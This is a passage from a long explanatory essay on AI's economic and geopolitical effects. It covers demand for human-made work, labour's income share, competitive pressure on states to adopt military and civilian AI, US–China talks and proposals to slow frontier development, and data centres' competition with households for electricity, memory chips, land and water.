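In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people's opinions of AI writing affect what they will pay for it. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Half of the readers believed a published author had written it, and the other half knew that AI had. Those who knew rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but both groups were willing to give up almost the same share of a 50-cent bonus, and to do almost the same amount of typing, to read the ending. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human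 writing, but even among them, believing that a person wrote the story made no significant difference to what they offered. The experiment may understate the preference for human writing, because people who are halfway through a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it.

How researchers present the work also matters. Columbia Business School describes experiments from *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* in which people valued human-made art more when they compared it with AI art, but gave the same piece no extra value when nobody mentioned AI. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues likewise suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that side-by-side comparison could explain why earlier findings conflict. Comparison cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the game buyers also saw both kinds of work with labels.

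The type of product probably explains more. Imas's participants paid real money for the prints too, and valued a unique human-made print much more highly than a unique AI-made one. The price of the human-made print dropped sharply when they learned that there were 500 copies, which he takes to mean that it no longer felt like a connection with the artist. Most of what people buy, including computer games, is closer to the print with 500 copies. In *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich (2026) registered a further test, with auctions of art prints and of mugs with human or AI poems on them.

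Evidence from a real business supports the same conclusion as the games. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compared an online image marketplace before and after it allowed AI-generated images, which it labeled. The total number of images for sale soared, the number made by people fell sharply, and customers chose AI images over human-made ones.

Even buyers who do care need a way to tell who made something. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were human-made or AI-made. The median participant got 60 percent right. Participants tended to believe that a person had made their favourite picture, and they were often wrong. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third named an AI-made favourite that they thought was human-made. A dishonest seller could therefore collect the premium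 without employing an artist, unless someone trustworthy certified the work.

### Nursing, worship, sport and live performance

A patient can see whether the nurse is a person, so passing AI off as human is less of a problem in care. The stakes are also higher than a few cents and a minute of play. A frightened patient may want someone who understands fear, or someone to hold responsible if treatment goes wrong. But high stakes could also favour AI if it made fewer mistakes. The survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that the median person would pay $8.99 a month for AI help at work but only $2 for AI help with mental health and emotional support. This fits a preference for human care, though it doesn't show what the same people would pay a therapist.

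Hospitals, insurers and governments often choose and pay for patients' care, and they may value human contact less than patients do. The sociologist Allison Pugh observed and interviewed more than 100 therapists, teachers, physicians, chaplains and other workers. She tells Eisenberg in *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us* that automation and employers' drive for efficiency are breaking down the personal connection at the centre of this work.

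A congregation might consider any blessing from an AI invalid. Greater skill would not help then, whereas in Restrepo's model enough extra compute can make up for a missing human touch. Sport is similar to worship because spectators pay to see people compete. Computers play chess far better than any person, but people still spend more on watching human players.

Such preferences could last indefinitely and still support few jobs, because millions of people can watch the same match. Live performance needs more workers, since a theatre has limited seats. But Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) reports that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of American GDP, and that wages in the sector account for less than 0.6 percent.

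Conlon and Schwardmann accept that their results may not extend to markets with stars, such as music and books. They also think that buyers who got to know a particular designer might become more loyal than buyers who only read a label. This loyalty would matter most for teachers and therapists, whose students and clients may see them every week for years.

### How many jobs, and who would pay?

Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States by Imas's count, or roughly three in ten workers. But many of them, such as hospital billing clerks and hotel cleaners, have little contact with customers, so demand for human contact would do little to protect their jobs. If contact made up a third of the work and AI did the rest, today's demand would support only about 17 million full-time jobs. People would have to buy three times as much contact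 to keep all 50 million employed. Imas told Patel that nobody has yet collected the data needed to tell which jobs are relational, such as how much more people would pay to have a person do each task.

He expects demand to grow as people get richer. Trammell shows how far this could go with a simple formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so this consumer cares little about human work. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit. If L stays at 1 while machines produce more and more, spending changes as follows:

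| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have had their fill of everything else, a mild preference is enough to direct nearly all their spending to human work.

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, because inventors keep creating new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing cars and smartphones, could have wrongly predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Similarly, original Coca-Cola has fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, even though no rival is identical to it. AI could invent new products much faster than people have. Human services also take up time, so people may turn down even a free concert if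 something much more entertaining is available.

Imas replies that craftsmen lost their customers when most households were too poor to refuse a cheaper shirt, and that richer households may choose differently. Trammell also rejects a stronger claim than Imas makes. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and argues only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy. Nursing and teaching grew while no machine could do those jobs, so their growth is only weak evidence that people would choose a human nurse over an equally capable robot.

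Workers' pay would also depend on how much customers spend on human work. If people spent a tenth of all income on it, the labour share would be 10 percent instead of 60, and the economy would have to be six times as large for total wages to match today's. If the owners of machines reinvested half of all income and a tenth of the rest went to human work, the economy would have to be twelve times as large. Trammell thinks wealth may increasingly belong to people who seek status by owning more capital than their rivals, and they would spend little on services such as personal chefs.

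People without property could not escape this by working for one another. Patel points out that they would still want machine-made goods, so money would keep going to the machines' owners. If an owner pays a music teacher a dollar, and everyone who receives part of it spends a tenth of their share on human work, that dollar creates only about $1.11 in total wages. Owners would have to keep hiring people for wages to continue, and Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* suggests that these jobs would go to those with the right personal connections.

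Poor countries would have the fewest customers willing to pay more for work done by people. Imas says that his argument works best for rich countries, and he is more worried about the countries that make goods for them. If a garment factory in Bangladesh closes, its workers cannot easily move into jobs serving customers in rich countries, such as teaching fitness to clients in Chicago.

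## Are states forced to adopt AI?

A government could protect human work by law, for instance with a tax on automation, but the law would apply only within its own borders. If other countries let AI do the same work for less, the country that protected its workers might fall behind in wealth and military strength.

Falling behind is more dangerous for a state than for a firm. When a firm goes bankrupt, its employees and owners can start again elsewhere under the protection of courts and police. States have no authority above them, and a state that becomes too weak can lose territory or its independence. The lack of a higher authority also means that no one can tax all states the way a government can tax all firms.

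States are under less pressure to adopt AI than this suggests. Conquest has ended very few states since 1945, and a country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion by a much richer one. Badly run states, like badly run firms, can last for a long time.

### How competition narrows the choice

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed *military–economic adaptationism*, the theory that economic and military competition pushes societies towards a few of the many ways they could use technology. It is a version of *technological determinism*, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Constructivists, who oppose determinism, emphasise people's choices and values.

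Dafoe argued that both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale at which one looks. For example, a parliament might ban AI from deciding welfare claims, and the ban might last for decades. Someone who studied only that country would see a free choice, but if they studied all countries over a century, they might find that most governments had let AI decide, because those that did grew richer and others copied them.

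The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths are viable than we usually assume. It also considers the objection that these cases may be weak evidence about the modern era. If Dafoe's theory is right, this objection is strong, because societies that rarely traded or fought with one another had little reason to converge.

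### Japan and China under the same threat

Western warships forced both Japan and China to deal with much stronger powers in the middle of the nineteenth century. Japan rebuilt its state within a few decades and defeated Russia in 1905. China's imperial government collapsed a few years later, although China had seemed better placed to respond. It was large and wealthy and had an old, effective bureaucracy, while Japan's central authorities had only limited control of their country until 1868.

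In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) argue that Japan adopted foreign methods faster than China because of the two countries' past positions. They say a state adopts such methods quickly only if its leaders see the need and the officials and soldiers below them agree. China had long overshadowed Japan, so Japan's elite already believed their country was weak. China's elite trusted the old ways because their country had dominated its region for so long. Haym and Motin cite research which found that Chinese leaders took until 1900 to react, and reform failed even then.

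Japan's reforms displaced people, too. The new government introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the special role of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. Three years later it abolished their stipends. Many of the reformers were samurai themselves, but they gave up their class's position because they thought the country could not otherwise stay independent.

Two cases are too few to show how often threatened states reform, but China's case shows that rivalry does not force a state to adopt anything. A state can refuse for decades and suffer for it later. If Haym and Motin are right, the first governments to hand much of their work to AI may be ambitious middling powers rather than those whose present institutions have served them best.

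### Growth pays for power

Haym and Motin also explain why military rivalry used to benefit ordinary people. A strong army needs tax revenue, and they quote the sociologist Gianfranco Poggi, who said that a "more productive, better educated, happier population" would provide more of it. Rulers who feared their neighbours therefore had a reason to build schools. If AI produced most of the revenue, the same fear would give rulers a reason to build data centres, which would make the intelligence curse worse.

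The economic pressure would remain even if every state banned AI weapons. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that the most profound military effects may come from general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, rather than from weapons such as aircraft carriers.

Differences in growth add up quickly. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One uses AI freely and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other protects human jobs and grows by 3 percent (these growth rates are invented). After 20 years, the first economy is 3.7 times as large. If the first country spends 3 percent of its output on its armed forces, the second has to spend about 11 percent of its own to match it. A country that relied on a small nuclear arsenal for its safety might not need to match its rival's spending, though it would still have less to offer allies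 and trading partners.

### Faster war and automatic retaliation

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave an early general statement of the military argument. AI can process battlefield information faster than officers can. Once one side uses it to act sooner, the other side has less time to think and needs AI as well. Eventually, people can no longer follow events and have to leave the decisions to machines. In 2020, an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights.

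Automatic retaliation is the most dangerous form of AI adoption by states. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If two states had both automated their response, an error like this could start a war before anyone could step in. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. The market soon recovered, but deaths in a war would be permanent.

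They also point out that leaders who send machines into battle don't have to answer to the public for dead soldiers. That would take away one of the ways people influence their governments.

Speed matters much more for some decisions than for others. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down a missile, but governments usually take weeks or months to decide whether to go to war, and a year to draw up a budget. The need for speed explains why militaries would automate air defence, but it gives states little reason to hand grand strategy or the civil service over to AI. To do that, a state would need to believe that AI decides better or more cheaply.

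### The fear of defeat

States might race even if they knew the race could kill everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who believe they have a 99 percent chance of losing a war unless they use AI militarily in a way that has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. Such leaders might accept the risk.

Their example can be extended to two states with a few more invented figures. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of defeat. If only one races, its own chance of defeat is 1 percent and the other's is 99 percent. Each state that races adds a separate 10 percent risk of extinction, which would come before either side had won. Counting defeat as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of 4, a state can expect the following losses:

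| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| The state races | 0.41 | 1.17 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, each loses more than twice as much as it would if both held back. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the layoff trap, except that there is no government to tax the states.

The result depends on how much worse than defeat leaders think extinction is. If they think it is ten times as bad, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. If five times, each state does best by copying the other, so a promise that both could trust would be enough for both to hold back. The 99 percent figure matters just as much. If racing alone, or being the only one not to race, changed a state's chance of defeat by only ten percentage points, neither state would gain by racing, even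 with extinction counted as 4. Anything that makes a lead in AI less decisive, such as a secure nuclear deterrent, therefore makes restraint easier.

### A weapon that states agreed to give up

Rival states have sometimes agreed to give up a type of weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues note that 15 countries are known to have had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and that such weapons have since become taboo. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a convention that bans developing or possessing them opened for signature in 1972.

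Biological weapons were unusually easy to give up. Germs spread unpredictably and can infect the army that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it lost little by renouncing biological ones, and a ban helped keep a cheap means of mass killing from poorer countries. But the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme for almost two decades.

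Inspectors could do more about missiles, which are large and easy to count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them while each side's inspectors checked the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

AI is much harder for states to give up than biological weapons because it is useful throughout the economy. A state that went without it would lose income even in peacetime.

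### Building AI and letting it decide

People lose influence when a state delegates decisions to AI, which it can do without joining the race to build the most capable systems. For example, it can leave welfare claims or air defence to fairly ordinary AI. A state that does join the race can still have people make every important decision. The race matters for displacement mainly because better AI makes delegation more tempting.

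Most proposals for restraint concern building AI rather than using it. They would give people more time to prepare, but a country that slowed its AI companies could still replace its officials with the AI it already had.

### Chip controls and the Trump–Xi talks

The United States is trying to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in November the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, under licence, was the H200, which is in the company's second tier. In the same week, the Commerce Department moved to restrict chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably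 many years behind.

Chinese AI models trail by much less. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American models. But the new rule may hurt more than the earlier ones. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. So far the controls seem to have slowed one competitor, and they give it a strong reason to make its own chips.

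The U.S. and Chinese governments are also talking about AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After President Xi visited Washington that month, China published a list of eight results, reproduced in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (China Military, 2026). They include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

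It is much less clear what the leaders agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised their differences, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for AI to remain under human control.

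Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. AsiaOne quotes him as saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow AI to choose every target once a general had approved the operation. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

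### Proposals to slow the frontier

Some employees of AI companies are also pressing for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also control the overall pace of progress and limit how fast companies can use AI to build its own successors. For example, he suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much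 stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. These aims conflict, since China may see little reason to accept limits from a rival that is also trying to cut off its chip supply. They could also support each other, because a country with a secure lead can slow down without losing it, and one short of chips may prefer an agreement to a race it expects to lose.

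The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the September call within a day, but the US and Chinese governments did not (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). The November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Leavy (2026) objected that Anthropic's plan would benefit China (*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*).

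Sacks has a point, because large companies can pay for evaluators and audits more easily than small ones can. The support of other large companies therefore doesn't disprove his charge. But companies would also support such rules if competition had trapped them, since each would lose ground by slowing down alone and all of them might gain from a rule that slowed everyone. The objection about China is more serious, because an American law would not cover the rival that matters most.

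### Is restraint beginning?

Governments can restrain their own companies. Parekh recounts that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. In September, senators negotiated a draft law that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

States have hardly begun to restrain their competition over AI. The dialogue and the incident channel don't require either side to give anything up, and the chip controls, which do impose a real burden, are an attempt to win the race. Restraint may still be possible. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed on the first limits to their nuclear arsenals only in 1972. An incident channel is a similar first step, though states may not have nine years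 to agree on limits for AI.

The measures under discussion also leave most of the displacement argument untouched:

| Measure | Would it slow the building of AI? | Would it keep decisions with people? |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | In China | No |
| Incident channel | No | No, but it could stop an accident from escalating |
| Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement | No | For major military operations |
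| Senate draft | If the government blocks a model | No |
| Amodei's proposals | In the United States | Partly, in the development of AI itself |

None of them would stop a government from replacing its tax officials or judges, or an economy from running with fewer and fewer people.

### What would make an agreement hold

An agreement holds if each side would lose more from its collapse than it could gain by cheating before the other side finds out. If a hidden AI project gains a state 5 units of advantage a month, and the state would lose 60 units if the agreement collapsed, cheating benefits it only if the project stays secret for more than a year. If AI progress becomes twice as fast and doubles the monthly gain, inspectors have to find the project within six months.

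*Verification* is easier for limits on building AI than for limits on using it. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could look for data centres much as they once counted missiles. It is far harder to check whether a person makes the decisions. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is formally involved but has little time to assess each one, and a state could remove even that officer in a moment by changing the software. Inspectors could examine the most dangerous systems, such as those that control nuclear weapons, but not every government office.

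Having *few competitors* also helps. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, and each country would suffer much of the harm from a race. This advantage could fade as the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance keeps falling, and within a few years a limit might have to bind twenty countries instead of two.

The parties to an agreement must also want roughly the same thing. Leaders have a selfish reason to keep command of their armies, since a ruler who hands it to AI might lose power along with everyone else. This makes an agreement on human control of weapons more likely than one on human jobs, from which rulers have less to gain. But a dictator with an obedient robot army would fully comply with a rule that people must stay in control, and the other citizens would have no more influence than if AI ruled them.

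## Do AI and people already compete for electricity, chips and land?

If AI had begun to price people out of scarce resources, the economy would change in recognisable ways long before anyone went hungry. In 2018 Korinek listed several developments that would fit the rise of machines as competitors:

- The inputs that AI needs most become more expensive.
- People's share of income falls.
- The things machines consume get cheaper faster than the things people consume.
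- Resources accumulate in the technology sector.

Resources are accumulating in the technology sector. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts 75 percent more in 2026. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and natural gas. Much of the money has to come from outside investors, so the trend could reverse if they lose confidence.

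Workers' share of income has also fallen, but the timing doesn't fit AI well as the cause. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for American business, it fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 56 percent in the early 2010s, a decade before today's AI chatbots. It was about 54 percent in 2025.

Computing has been getting cheaper relative to food and housing for more than half a century. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year.

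AI may also affect people by raising the price of the resources it needs. Korinek's examples in 2018 were programmers and land in Silicon Valley. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so programmers may not stay scarce. In 2026, disputes over the resources AI uses are mostly about electricity and memory chips.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the world's total. The IEA expects them to use about 950 by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. Much of this electricity is for ordinary computing, but AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more in 2025 than the year before, compared with 17 percent more for all data centres.

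Data centers use a much larger share of electricity in some places than in others. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts their share in 2024 at 4.5 percent for the United States and over 20 percent for Virginia. It cites a forecast that the national share will reach 9 to 17 percent by 2030. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory earlier forecast 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. In Ireland, the share rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office, and the grid operator expects about 30 percent by the early 2030s.

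| | Data centres' share of electricity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.5% (2025) | 3% (2030) |
| United States | 4.5% (2024) | 9–17% (2030) |
| Ireland | 22% (2024) | About 30% (early 2030s) |

If data centres' electricity consumption kept doubling every five years, it would equal the whole world's present consumption in about 2055. The IEA does not forecast this, and the world is far from the thousandfold growth in the earlier examples, but a few decades of steady doubling would make energy a serious constraint.

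### How an auction passes the cost to households

The clearest case of data centres making electricity more expensive for other people comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Besides paying for electricity, PJM's customers pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. An auction, normally held three years ahead, sets the price of this *capacity*:

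1. PJM forecasts peak demand, including demand from data centres that don't exist yet, and adds a reserve.
2. Owners of power plants name the lowest payment they would accept, and PJM takes the cheapest offers first.
3. Every plant that PJM accepts receives the same price, however little its owner asked for.
4. Electricity suppliers pay this price and recover it from their customers.

A little extra demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity households already use. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that in the auction for 2026/27, demand from large new users such as data centres raised total payments by 82.1 percent but the amount of capacity by only 0.7 percent.

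The price per megawatt per day rose from $28.92 for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26 and $325 for 2028/29, the most the rules allowed. A household that needs three kilowatts at peak times would account for about $2.60 a month at the first price and $30 at the last, not counting the cost of the reserve. Not everyone pays this much, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts (PJM, 2026).

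PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions, Utility Dive reports. These figures compare each auction with a hypothetical one without data centres. One could also blame slow power plant construction, because prices would have risen much less if supply had kept up.

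Households are also paying for data centres that may never open. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centres, and $6.2 billion of that was for ones that had not yet been built, according to Utility Dive. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts. PJM's planned extra purchase of capacity might shrink from 6,800 megawatts to 630 (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its next auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

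Capacity made up only about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, though that was up from 6.5 percent in 2024, according to Utility Dive. Households in the region still get their electricity, but they pay more for it, and much of the extra money goes to the owners of power plants that would have run anyway.

### When large users make electricity cheaper

Watten and colleagues estimate that data centres lowered the average American household's electricity rate by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. New demand can lower rates because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and other fixed costs and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. Customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for fixed costs, plus, say, 5 cents for fuel. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility needs no new lines, the fixed cost per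 kilowatt-hour falls to 8 cents. Even if fuel rises to 6 cents because less efficient plants have to run, everyone pays 14 cents instead of 15.

Comparing states could be misleading, because developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Companies laid fibre-optic cables along these highways, so states with more planned highway later attracted more data centres. A plan that old should have little other effect on electricity prices. But highways also attract factories and warehouses, which could lower rates in the same way. Watten and colleagues adjusted for each state's population and economic output, but this may not remove the effect entirely.

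Other studies disagree about whether data centres raise electricity rates, and by how much. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) mentions a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates after some American counties got their first data centre. It also reports that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the largest rate increases where demand had fallen, except in the PJM region.

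These findings are compatible with PJM's high prices, because the study by Watten and colleagues ends in 2024 and PJM's price jump took effect in June 2025. They warn in their summary that the effect could reverse if equipment shortages or slow permits make new capacity expensive.

How much data centres raise household electricity bills may depend on where companies can build power plants. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if, by 2030, developers finished all 371 data centres they have announced in Texas. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 more a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If companies could build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase would be 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

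### Dearer memory, and what it does to phones and computers

The competition over memory chips is more direct, because the same factories can supply data centres or makers of phones and laptops. In February 2026 the market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM, a computer's working memory, would rise by 90 to 95 percent in one quarter. For the next quarter, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) predicted a further rise of 58 to 63 percent. Together, these forecasts imply that prices would roughly triple in half a year. Flash memory, which stores files, followed a similar course.

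TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) reports that American cloud companies had locked in memory supplies, forcing other buyers to accept higher prices. In December 2025 the research firm IDC (2025) reported that Lenovo, Dell and other computer makers had told customers to expect price increases of 15 to 20 percent. Phone and laptop makers have also put less memory in their products or postponed improvements, which TrendForce describes as an essential way to save money.

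People lose something to AI when its demand for chips makes them pay more for a laptop or settle for one with less memory. They can delay replacing a laptop for a year, though, which is much longer than they can go without food or heating.

### Land and water

Data centres themselves take up very little land. If each gigawatt needs 1,000 acres, a rough figure for the largest sites, the 38.9 gigawatts in Zhou and colleagues' Texas scenario would need about 39,000 acres, or 0.03 percent of the state's farmland.

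Generating the electricity could take much more land. Suppose solar panels supplied all of it, took up six acres per megawatt of maximum output, and produced a quarter of that maximum on average. They would cover about 930,000 acres, or 0.7 percent of Texas farmland. That is only a hundredth of the cropland that fed American horses and mules in 1915.

Competition for particular sites is stronger. Companies are building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, and according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), all but two of these sites lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with at least 100,000 inhabitants. In northern Virginia, data centre developers bid against housebuilders for sites.

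Data centres also use a small share of the water consumed in the United States. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, an amount that American farmers use for irrigation in less than four hours. The power plants that supplied them consumed about 211 billion gallons, which is less than two days of irrigation. A large data centre can still strain the water supply of a small town in a dry region.

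### Shortages that new supply can end

Factories can make most of what AI companies are short of in 2026, including memory chips, gas turbines and transformers. Unlike land, these goods are not in fixed supply, so high prices should eventually bring more of them, though this may take years. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.

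Electricity takes longer. Developers can finish a data centre in two or three years, but planning and permits alone can take longer than that for a power plant. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) finds a lag of about three years between a county's first data centre and the construction of new grid capacity. Gas turbines are also in short supply. Lahvis and colleagues cite estimates that a new gas plant cost about $1,100 per kilowatt of capacity in 2022 and as much as $3,000 by early 2026.

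Electricity supply seems to be responding to demand. In 2026, developers of 811 generation projects applied to connect to PJM's grid. The projects would together provide about 220 gigawatts, more than PJM's expected peak demand of 156 gigawatts that year, though developers often abandon such projects. Turbine makers also plan to expand, but cautiously, because they built too many factories in past booms.

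PJM's price cap protects households now but may prolong the shortage. Without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cost about $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, according to Power Magazine. But by some estimates, a new gas plant needs an auction price well above the cap, so the cap may discourage construction that would lower prices later.

Investors don't seem to expect a lasting shortage of energy. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not raised those of energy companies in general, because its demand is too small compared with the whole sector. However, the share prices of companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment have become more closely tied to AI. We would expect this pattern if equipment were scarce for a few years but energy were not.

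A shortage could still last a long time if demand kept growing as fast as supply. But PJM expects growth in peak demand to slow, from about 4 percent a year until 2030 to 1.3 percent a year between 2036 and 2046. That forecast could be much too low if AGI arrives, because AI would then have far more work to do.

### Who is bidding

Companies, not AI systems, buy the electricity that AI uses. They buy it to provide services to people and other companies, and would switch off a data centre that nobody paid to use. In Korinek's model, machines absorb resources to maintain and multiply themselves. Today's market is closer to the case he described with Stiglitz, in which ordinary people compete with richer people for the same resources. Many households that pay more for electricity also use AI, though the benefit may not make up for the higher cost.

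But companies that serve people can still outbid other people. Suppose an AI chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour. If the price of electricity rose fivefold, the chip's electricity would cost 52 cents an hour, and its owner would still have $1.48 for hardware and profit. The same increase would raise a family's monthly bill from $150 to $750, and the family would have to cut back.

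For now, voters can influence the outcome. About 70 percent of Americans oppose data centres near their homes, and many cities and towns have suspended construction or resisted projects. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect households from higher bills. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this pledge under PJM's current rules, because one auction sets the price for everyone. He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction.

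### The energy needed to feed a person and to run AI

The outcome of a Malthusian race depends on how much each side can produce with the resources it uses. A rough comparison is possible for office work, but its result varies greatly with the assumptions.

A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in 2.8 kilowatt-hours of energy. Growing, processing, transporting and cooking food in the United States takes roughly seven times as much energy as the food contains, so feeding this person uses about 20 kilowatt-hours of fuel a day.

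Suppose an AI's day of work consists of ten long tasks that use 60 watt-hours of electricity each. Each task uses 200 times as much as a simple text query, which takes 0.3 watt-hours, and the IEA says such tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much. Alternatively, suppose the work keeps the chip from the earlier example busy for eight hours. A gas power station burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity, so the AI figures have to be doubled for a fair comparison.

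| One day's work | Fuel used |
|---|---|
| Feeding a person | 20 kWh |
| AI, ten tasks of 60 watt-hours | 1.2 kWh |
| AI, one chip for eight hours | 21 kWh |

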